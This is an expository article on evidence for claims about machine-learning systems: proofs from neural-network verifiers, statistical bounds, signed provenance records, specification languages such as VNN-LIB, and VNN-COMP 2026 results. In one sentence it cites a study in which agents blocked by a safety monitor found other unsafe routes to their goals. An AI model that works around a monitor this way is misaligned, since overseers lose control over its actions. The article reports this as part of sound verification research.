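# Formal, statistical and provenance evidence for claims about machine-learning systems

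## Claims, evidence and what makes evidence checkable

Companies that build machine-learning systems may claim that a classifier withstands small changes to its input, that a language model rarely reveals private data, or that a model learned only from the data they list. A buyer or regulator usually cannot test such a claim, because the company holds the model, the data and the computers. Researchers have tried several ways to back these claims with evidence that another party can check without taking the company's word. The evidence may be a mathematical proof about the model, a statistical bound derived from tests, or a signed record of how the model was built or run.

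These lines of work began separately. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave an algorithm that could prove statements about neural networks with 300 computing units, while earlier tools had handled 10 or 20. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for a technique that works on far larger networks by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the majority answer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) approached the problem from policy. By then, over 80 AI organisations had published statements of principle, but outsiders could seldom tell whether the organisations were following them.

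Brundage and colleagues asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. This sense of "verifiable" is looser than that in formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof. They sorted the means of checking into three groups. Institutions supply outside audits, exercises in which a team attacks a system to find its flaws, rewards for reporting flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Software supplies logs of how a system was made and what it did, tools for interpreting models, and methods that protect private data. Hardware supplies secure chips and precise measurements of computing power. They also adopted assurance cases, which link a top-level claim to its evidence by explicit argument, from aviation and nuclear safety. In 2020 they expected little from formal verification for machine learning in the short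 run, because they considered the techniques immature and most real models too large for them. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

Their sample claims vary considerably in how checkable they are. An auditor can check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" by comparing the written protocols with the logs, but has nothing to check "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" against.

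### What a claim has to name

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A network computes one list of numbers from another in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's values by constants called weights, adds the products and one more constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A classifier's last layer gives each class a number called the class score, and the program normally answers with the highest-scoring class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities.

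A language model does the same with text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into the next-token distribution. The program typically draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different answers, so claims about a language model are often about how frequently something happens.

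Suppose a firm sells a program that reads handwritten digits and tells its customers, "this classifier is robust". Nobody can check that claim, because it doesn't specify which changes to a digit count. If a customer finds that the program reads a smudged seven as a one, the firm can reply that the smudge was too big to count. If every change counts, the claim is false from the start, since anyone can paint a one over the seven. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a proposed defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause an error, is often either impossible or trivial to falsify without a threat model. A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

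The firm's sentence becomes checkable once it specifies the system, the property, the inputs and the assumptions. The system must be specified down to the file of weights, the preparation of the image and the machine's arithmetic. The property might be that the predicted digit stays the same, which is separate from whether the digit was right to begin with. To specify the inputs, Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, takes one image of 784 pixels, each a number from 0 for black to 1 for white, and considers all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. A network that gives the same answer on all of them is locally robust at that image. The assumptions include what an attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) contains a good example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when no input value changes by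 more than 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the network.

The scope of a guarantee is the system, property, inputs and assumptions that the evidence covers. Both the firm making a claim and its critics must keep to that scope. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence claimed to withstand any change with an L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length, of at most 1.5. An attacker who succeeds with changes that exceed this limit but are small by another measure, such as the largest change to any single pixel, has learned something useful about the defence but has not disproved the claim.

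### Proofs, statistical bounds and records

A proof covers every input in a set. One of Albarghouthi's first examples is a tiny network that computes max(0, 2x + 1). If x is any number from 0 to 1, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output cannot exceed 3. This proves the bound for infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. For the digit program the set is finite but still too large to test in full. With 256 shades of grey, every pixel can take at least 26 values within the permitted 0.1, so a single image of a seven has more than 10^1,100 permitted variations. Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind for prototype networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. They showed, for example, that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

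Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either quality is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. An ordinary search for adversarial examples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because it can never find an example where none exists. It is not sound, because it may miss an example that does exist. A guarantee needs soundness but not completeness, since an incomplete verifier merely fails to confirm some true properties. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the values that the units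 compute), while sound methods that gave up completeness scaled further.

A statistical bound covers a distribution of inputs and has a confidence level. Say a company draws 1,000 prompts at random from its customers' requests, and the language model leaks private data in none of its answers. If the true rate of leaks were 0.3% or more, the probability of 1,000 clean answers would be at most 0.997^1,000, just under 5%. The company can therefore state at 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. The 95% is a property of the procedure, not of this one result. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains that if someone sampled the same population many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

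Such tests miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials. The company's bound also covers only prompts like those its customers send, and someone trying to extract private data will choose prompts differently.

Adding attacks to the tests does not by itself solve this problem if the result is still an average. A figure such as 90% accuracy under attack already allows for failures, so one more failure cannot refute it, as Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. A single counterexample does refute a certificate that the answer holds for every change up to a given size. To look for weaknesses that the average hides, Jung and Szyller picked training images near the border between two classes, gave them wrong labels,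 and after training measured how often a small change to such an image made the model predict the true label. With one standard defence and 1% of the training images relabelled, the attack succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images whose wrong label the model had learned, compared with 36.82% for conventional attacks on correctly classified images. Some gap was to be expected because they had selected the images as weak spots. Accuracy under attack, the usual measure, stayed largely the same with the weak spots in place, which is more telling than the gap.

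A record covers how people made or ran a system, which can seldom be determined from its outputs alone. The provenance of a model or dataset is the history of where it came from and what people did to it. Suppose a hospital buys a model that an outside laboratory has tested. The laboratory publishes a signed statement, called an attestation, that it tested the file with a certain fingerprint. The hospital computes the fingerprint of the file it received, and if the two match, it has the file that the laboratory named.

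The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any size into a string of fixed length. NIST requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives a specified output, or two different inputs that give the same output. The second requirement stops the maker from preparing two models with the same fingerprint and giving one to the laboratory and the other to the hospital. The laboratory adds a digital signature to its statement using a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, this establishes who signed, that nobody has altered the text since, and that the signer cannot disown it later. It does not establish that the statement is true, because a laboratory that never ran the tests could produce an equally valid signature.

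Customers often send prompts to a server without ever receiving the model file, so the provider could secretly run a smaller model than the one it advertises. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the provider can use a commitment to address this. Like a hash, a commitment fixes a large body of data, such as the weights, in a short fingerprint, so the provider cannot later change the data unnoticed. The provider can also open the commitment at chosen positions and prove that the values there match the fingerprint. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, which assures the customer, while keeping the weights secret, that the committed model produced that answer.

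### The trusted base

All such evidence depends on things its user has to take on trust, which together make up the trusted base. The phrase adapts a term from computer security. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines that term as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a system's security policy. The hospital's trusted base includes the hash function, the laboratory's care with its secret key, and the laboratory's honesty. For the customer of a remote model, the trusted base depends on the method, as Xia and colleagues set out. If the method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that signs a report of what it ran, the customer has to trust the chip's vendor and the design of the protected area. If several providers repeat the same computation and a referee settles disputes, at least one provider has to be honest.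 A zero-knowledge proof relies instead on assumptions about cryptography.

Relying on a proof about a neural network usually means trusting the verifier that produced it, which is a complicated program that may contain errors. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a remedy in which the verifier outputs a proof that a separate program checks, so the user needs to trust only the checker. These proofs can become too large to be practical, and the paper's best method for shrinking them reduced their size by 37% to 82% on average.

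*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents built checkers for the answers of automated solvers, states its trusted base more openly than most projects do. Its "trust manifest" lists the parts that must still be trusted, including the core of the proof assistant Isabelle, the software that runs it, and the programs that read in each problem. It also lists what the project never trusts, including the agents' own tests and reports, and the solver z3 wherever a checker has certified the answer. In one run, the checkers certified 95.9% of the proof obligations of a software library, but 87 still depended on z3.

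Even a perfect checker confirms only reasoning about the network as a mathematical object. Szász and colleagues show that the deployed network, which computes with rounded numbers on a real machine, can behave differently, so anyone who relies on the proof also relies on the deployed network matching the mathematical one. The property must also be stated correctly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying zero-knowledge proof systems, counts the statement of a theorem as part of the trusted base, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, suppose a mistake in the digit program's specification restricts it to images with pixel values above 1. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so there are no such images, and every property holds for all of them.

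## Writing the specification a system is checked against

Before a verifier can prove anything, someone has to turn the requirement into a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and for which inputs. This is easiest when the requirement already concerns physical quantities. The aircraft networks described above are part of a system called ACAS Xu. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft in feet, the direction θ in which that aircraft lies and its heading ψ relative to one's own, both in radians, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int, in feet per second. The network returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

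As a specification, the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching becomes:

- Input condition: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.
- Output condition: at least one other score is lower than the score for "clear of conflict".

Exactly opposite headings differ by π, about 3.14, so ψ ≥ 3.10 means the two aircraft are almost head-on. The property holds for all 42 networks researchers tested it on.

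The specification for local robustness of the digit program at its image of a seven has the same two parts. The input condition is that each of the 784 pixels x_i lies between 0 and 1 and within 0.1 of the original pixel p_i. The output condition is that the score for seven exceeds each of the other nine scores.

The specification given to a verifier usually states the opposite of what its author wants to prove. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that specification files in this annual competition describe counterexamples. For an image of a seven, the file describes an image within the permitted distance on which any other digit scores at least as high as seven. If the verifier shows that no such image exists, the network is robust within that distance of the original.

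### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Most verifiers read these conditions in a common language called VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file in ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so tool makers implemented incompatible variants. Specification writers could not state whether they meant rounded or exact numbers. It also assumed one network with one input and one output.

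That last restriction excludes some quite ordinary requirements. Suppose a lender wants to be sure that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if debt stays the same. This compares two runs of one network. Users of version 1.0 had to merge two copies into a single file, and Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the one in use. In version 2.0 the lender can write the following, after a line that gives the version:

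```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input P float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output S float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input Q float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output T float32 [1,1]))
(assert (< P[0,0] Q[0,0]))
(assert (== P[0,1] Q[0,1]))
(assert (> S[0,0] T[0,0]))
```

P and Q are two applicants, each with an income and a debt, and S and T are their scores. The assertions describe a counterexample in which the second applicant earns more, owes the same and scores lower. A practical query would also limit income and debt to realistic ranges. The "equal-to" line requires both declarations to use the same model file, which lets a verifier reuse results about one copy when checking the other.

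Version 2.0 can also relate two networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after compression. It handles networks with several inputs, such as a photograph and its metadata, or several outputs, and it can constrain values inside a network. A specification must declare number types, and the language rejects comparisons between values of different types.

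The limits of the older format have affected what people verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller whose output condition depends on the input. The format could not express this directly, so the benchmark's proposers added a connection that carries the input through to the output. Another benchmark, on electrical power flow, needs sines and cosines, so its proposers built those formulas into the network. Version 2.0 would still require this workaround because its arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. In a third case, the original system was a tree of networks in which one chooses the next. The proposers trained a single larger network to replace it, so a proof about the replacement does not carry over to the tree.

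ONNX does not formally define what a network file computes. Roy and colleagues therefore define the meaning of a query relative to a "network theory", a list of definitions that someone must supply for each ONNX version, and they checked the standard's consistency in the proof assistant Agda. Version 2.0 of the language was adopted quickly. Every benchmark in the competition's regular track had a 2.0 version in 2026, though some tools fell back on 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

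### Turning sentences into boxes

When a requirement concerns language, there is no obvious way to specify which inputs it applies to. For example, several proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, propose a small classifier that recognises such questions before they reach the chatbot, so that a tightly controlled program can answer instead.

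The researchers start with 3,400 questions such as "Are you a robot?" and generate variants of each one by adding typing errors, changing words, or asking a language model to rephrase it. An embedding model, which is meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together, turns each variant into a list of numbers. The classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence. For each original question, the researchers rotate the data to get a tighter fit, then take the smallest and largest value among its variants in each of the 30 dimensions. These limits form a box, and the specification requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box as a question about identity. The group turned this method into safeNLP, a benchmark for the 2024 competition that contains 1,080 such boxes.

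The size of the boxes strongly affects both how many variants they contain and whether a verifier can prove them. When Casadio and colleagues drew a tiny cube around each question, a verifier proved 88.67% of the cubes, but the cubes contained only 1.95% of 144,500 generated variants. One large box around the whole class, cut back to exclude other sentences, contained 50.91% of the variants, but the verifier could not prove it. Boxes built from word-level variants contained 47.67%, and after training aimed at such boxes, a more precise verifier proved 45.12% of the boxes.

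In a later experiment with stronger paraphrases, the best network had 21.89% of its boxes proved, and those boxes contained 21.65% of 44,013 variants. For a similar filter that recognises medical questions, the figures were 73.47% and 70.6%. The two numbers in each pair are close, as one would expect if a proved box mostly contains its own variants. The test variants came from the same rewriting methods, applied to the same questions, as the boxes, so these figures give little evidence of how often a question that a real user phrases from scratch would fall inside a proved box and be covered by the guarantee.

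Most points in a box in embedding space don't correspond to any sentence. An image with slightly altered pixels is still an image, but a point between two sentence embeddings is usually just a list of numbers, and nobody can run the embedding model backwards to find out what it means. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. The gap makes proofs unnecessarily hard, because a verifier may reject a box over a point that no user could produce.

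A box may also contain sentences that don't belong there. The researchers looked for variants of sentences from the opposite class and found them in at most 3 of the 3,400 boxes (0.09%). One was a variant of "Are you a chump?". In these cases the proof guarantees the wrong answer. The harm here is small, because the chatbot only tells someone that it is a chatbot when they didn't ask.

The 0.09% counts only sentences that started in the wrong class, and leaves out questions about identity whose meaning changed during rewriting. When two annotators examined 50 rewrites by the language model, one judged that 20% no longer deserved their label and the other said 24%. A filter on distance between embeddings removes some rewrites, but it relies on the embedding model to measure meaning. The annotators also often disagreed about which sentences had changed class. Across the 290 pairs they rated,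 their agreement on this was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of the specification is therefore uncertain before any verifier runs.

Even a perfect set of boxes would cover only the classifier. Whether the chatbot discloses that it is a machine also depends on the program that answers after the classifier recognises the question.

### Requirements with no formula

It is often more practical to specify a language model's output with a program than with inequalities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines an oracle as a deterministic procedure that checks whether a complete response satisfies the property. Its verifier treats the oracle as a black box and bounds the probability that a model's response passes. The guarantee is relative to the oracle, so if the oracle misrepresents the intended property, the bounds apply to the wrong property.

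Their three oracles illustrate this. For privacy, a response fails if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from a published collection of messages from the company Enron. A leaked address that is not on the list therefore passes, while a listed one fails even if the model only copied it from the prompt, because the oracle does not check the prompt. For code security, the oracle is a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and it searches for patterns known to be unsafe. It cannot recognise all insecure code, because the general problem is undecidable. For toxicity, a learned classifier scores the response and every prefix of it, and any score of 0.5 or more counts as a failure, so a response that quotes an insult to condemn it could fail.

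String matching also handles paraphrase poorly. Casadio and colleagues told the language model Vicuna to answer any question about its nature with "I am a large language model", then searched its answers for that phrase. Accepting variations such as "I am a chatbot" raised the score, which combines missed questions and false alarms, only from 54% to 56%. In a parallel test on medical questions, some answers contained the required refusal but then gave medical advice, so a search for the refusal passes them even though they break the rule.

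Another language model can act as the judge and assess the answer's meaning. This fits the definition of an oracle only if the judge runs deterministically, and a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. Judges are hard to avoid for the long behaviour documents that laboratories publish, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, because string matching cannot determine whether an answer was honest or suitably cautious. Rules may also conflict, for example when a full answer to a medical question would be both useful and risky, and the judge must then decide which rule takes priority. A claim that a model follows its document in 95% of cases is therefore incomplete without the identity of the judge and an account of how cases were chosen and conflicts settled.

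The specification should also report how often independent judges agree. In the chatbot study, annotators agreed poorly even on the much narrower question of whether a sentence still asked about the chatbot's identity. Statistical methods can correct a failure rate for a judge's measured errors, but they need a reference answer, and an ambiguous rule may not provide one.

Research on written principles has not always met this standard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. It placed Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a written list of principles, among 12 studies at high risk of bias. Problems in that group included narrow tests, claims of effectiveness without numbers, and model judges with no ground truth.

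### How specifications fail

Some specifications are too easy to satisfy. The chatbot boxes only require the classifier to recognise questions about identity, so a classifier that gave every sentence that label would satisfy them all. Training against the boxes can push a network in that direction. With one embedding model, Casadio and colleagues found that such training raised the share of identity questions recognised in the test set from 87.29% to 99.80%, but lowered the share of flagged sentences that were identity questions from 96.74% to 60.18%. Any report of proved boxes should include the rate of false alarms.

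The author can test whether any input satisfies the input condition by removing the output condition and having the verifier search for an input that meets what remains. If there is none, as with the pixel values above 1 in the digit example, the original proof applied to no inputs.

Missing cases are harder to notice. The ACAS Xu property above requires ψ ≥ 3.10, but headings run from −π to π, so the property omits an aircraft at ψ = −3.12, which is also flying almost straight at the system's own aircraft. A specification can also be too strict. Another ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it, and the developers later accepted the behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

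A rule about an agent's individual actions can miss what happens over a whole task. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

An author can also make mistakes when translating the intended property into logic. In the robustness query for the seven, a counterexample is an image on which any of the nine other digits scores higher than seven, so the nine conditions are joined with "or". If the author writes "and" instead, the verifier searches for an image on which all nine score higher than seven. A fragile network may have no such image. The verifier would then correctly report that none exists, and the author would mistake this for proof of robustness.

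Ordinary language leaves more room for such errors. Suppose an agent must log in before it reads customer data. In linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, this is (not read) W login, where "W" means that the left side holds at least until the right side does. A translator might instead produce the formula for "whenever the agent reads data, it logs in later". That formula is also well formed, but it allows the agent to read the data before logging in.

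Language models now do much of this translation. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL were correct in meaning. PDDL is a planning language that describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. The translations usually follow its grammar, so a program that reads them reports no error. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the reviewers gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. A simple precaution is to try the formula on a few plans that a person has already judged, such as one that reads the data and then logs in, which would expose the wrong formula.

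## Proving a property of a network by bounding its outputs

Proving a specification usually means showing that the maximum of some quantity is below a limit. For the digit program, the quantity is the lead that any other digit's score has over the score for seven, and its maximum over the permitted images must be below zero. Computing the exact maximum can take extremely long, so most verifiers start with an upper bound, a number that the maximum cannot exceed. A bound below zero proves the property, but a bound above zero leaves the question open because the true maximum may still be below zero.

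A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show where such bounds come from. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let

```
a = x1 + x2
b = x1 − x2
y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)
```

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network as its running example, with inputs from 0 to 1. Suppose one specification requires y ≤ 3 and another requires y ≤ 2.5. The network satisfies both, since the largest value of y is 2, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. A verifier can prove each one only if it bounds y tightly enough.

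### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation computes a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. To find the smallest value, it does the reverse. ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

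In the example, a is largest when both inputs are 1 and smallest when both are −1, so it lies in [−2, 2]. The largest value of b is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the smallest is −2. Each ReLU therefore returns a value between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4, which proves neither specification.

The bound is loose because the method treats a and b as if they could vary independently, although they depend on the same inputs. The sum a reaches 2 only if x2 = 1, and b reaches 2 only if x2 = −1, so they can never both be 2. This looseness builds up from layer to layer in a deep network. But the method needs only two numbers per unit, so it is fast enough to run at every step of training.

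### Linear relaxation and the CROWN family

A better bound keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. Weighted sums cause no difficulty, since a sum of linear expressions is linear. ReLU is the obstacle, and linear relaxation encloses it between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, then

```
αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)      for any α from 0 to 1
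```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over this range. A unit whose range does not cross zero needs no approximation, because ReLU(z) is then either z over the whole range or 0 over the whole range. Researchers call such units stable and the others unstable.

Both hidden units in the example are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

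```
y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = (a + b)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

The x2 terms cancel, which accounts for the dependence that interval bounds leave out. The resulting upper bound on y is 3, which proves y ≤ 3 but not y ≤ 2.5.

CROWN and its successors bound the outputs of large networks by working backwards. They first write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. For an upper bound, they replace each unstable ReLU with its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. They then express the result in terms of the previous layer and repeat until only the inputs remain. The limits l and u for each unit come from calculating bounds for that unit earlier.

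The slope α of the lower line can be any value from 0 to 1, and the choice can greatly affect how tight the bound is. Setting α = 1/2 for both units gives y ≥ x1, hence y ≥ −1, while α = 0 gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. The tool α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe. Because every slope in this range gives a valid bound, stopping the search early can loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

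Several other tools use zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that range from −1 to 1. Each unstable unit adds a new term for its approximation error. In the example, the inputs are the terms e1 and e2, and the error terms are e3 and e4. The result is y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches that of linear relaxation, but the lower bound is worse because the standard zonotope method encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, here with slope 1/2.

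### Branch and bound

The remaining slack comes from bounding ReLU on both sides of zero at once. ReLU is exactly linear on each side, so a verifier can split the problem by the sign of a hidden unit's input and bound each case separately.

- If a ≤ 0, then ReLU(a) = 0 and y ≤ b/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This case needs no further work.
- If a ≥ 0, then ReLU(a) = a and y ≤ a + b/2 + 1, which can still be as large as 3. The verifier therefore splits this case on b.
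- If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- If a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, then y = a ≤ 2.

The three finished cases cover every input, so y ≤ 2 everywhere.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 3 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | no | no |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | yes | no |
| Relaxation with splitting | 2 | yes | yes |

If the specification had required y ≤ 1.9, splitting could not have proved it, and the verifier would have needed a counterexample such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0. Most tools search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, typically by following the gradient of the output. A branch-and-bound verifier for ReLU networks can be complete because the remaining problem is linear once the sign of every hidden unit is fixed.

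The sign conditions can also help tighten the bounds. In the case a ≥ 0, adding βa to the upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, and a good choice of β can make it tighter. This is the β in α,β-CROWN. The small example does not need it.

Splitting on k unstable units can produce up to 2^k cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so it could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid most of these cases in the same way that the example avoided splitting the case a ≤ 0 on b. Splitting units in a good order also helps, and for networks with few inputs, some tools split the input ranges instead of the hidden units.

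### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Another approach is to write the network and the negated property as constraints and give them to an exact solver. Albarghouthi calls such techniques constraint-based, in contrast to abstraction-based methods, which pass whole sets of inputs through a network. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLU.

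To prove y ≤ 2.5, Reluplex searches for a counterexample. Let p and q be the outputs of the two hidden units. The algorithm first satisfies the linear constraints, allowing violations of the ReLU conditions. It might try x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which give a = b = 1, and set p = q = 1.3. The sum p + q is 2.6, which is high enough for a counterexample, but p should be ReLU(1) = 1. Reluplex can repair this by raising a to 1.3. Because x1 cannot exceed 1, x2 must then be at least 0.3, so b is at most 0.7 while q is still 1.3. If the same unit needs repair too many times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases by the sign of that unit's input. Here no case has a solution, which proves the property.

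Mixed-integer programming gives each hidden unit a switch d that is either 0 or 1. For the first unit the constraints are

```
p ≥ 0,   p ≥ a,   p ≤ 2d,   p ≤ a + 2(1 − d)
```

The inequalities force p = a if d = 1 and p = 0 if d = 0. The 2s in them come from the limits that interval propagation found for a. A solver maximises p + q, usually starting with a relaxed problem in which d may be any number from 0 to 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives 2p ≤ a + 2, the same upper line as in the linear relaxation. The solver starts with a bound of 3 and lowers it to 2 by fixing the switches, so it also uses branch and bound. Tighter limits on each unit give it a better starting bound, and α,β-CROWN uses this approach for smaller networks, with limits from its own bound propagation.

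### Why some networks defeat every method

For a ReLU network, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence lets someone check a "yes" answer quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Here the evidence can be the sign of each hidden unit's input at the counterexample, because fixing these signs leaves a linear problem, which can be solved quickly.

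To show that verification is as hard as anything in NP, researchers turn logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns each variable into an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. "A" then has the value x and "not A" the value 1 − x. If the three parts of a clause have values v1, v2 and v3, the clause contributes four hidden units to the output:

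```
(2/3)·[ReLU(v1 − 1/2) + ReLU(v2 − 1/2) + ReLU(v3 − 1/2)]
   − ReLU((v1 + v2 + v3)/3 − 1/3)
```

If t parts of a clause are true, the first line equals t/3, and for t of at least 1, the second subtracts (t − 1)/3. A satisfied clause therefore adds exactly 1/3, however many of its parts are true, and a false clause adds 0. With m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 if some assignment satisfies the whole formula and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. This also holds when inputs can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because Soltanalian proves that rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays at or below (m − 1)/3 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

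Verification remains hard even for simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with a fixed number of layers, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the result to networks whose parameters come from a very small set of values. Hard cases also do not require contrived weights that line up exactly. Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks and does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

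One more precise result relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed that, if the hypothesis is true, verifying a network by going through every region on which it is linear is essentially optimal. This takes time of the order of n^(hd) for h hidden layers of n units and d inputs, or about 10^51 steps for an ACAS Xu network. OpenAI and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the optimality claim is now unsupported, but the NP-hardness results stand. The refutation does not make verification faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with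 fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

### How verifiers performed in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP best shows how verifiers perform on networks that people actually propose. Each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit, which ranges from 20 seconds for a safeNLP box to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

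The regular track had 24 benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, with 3,373 problems in all. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Rank | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
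| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
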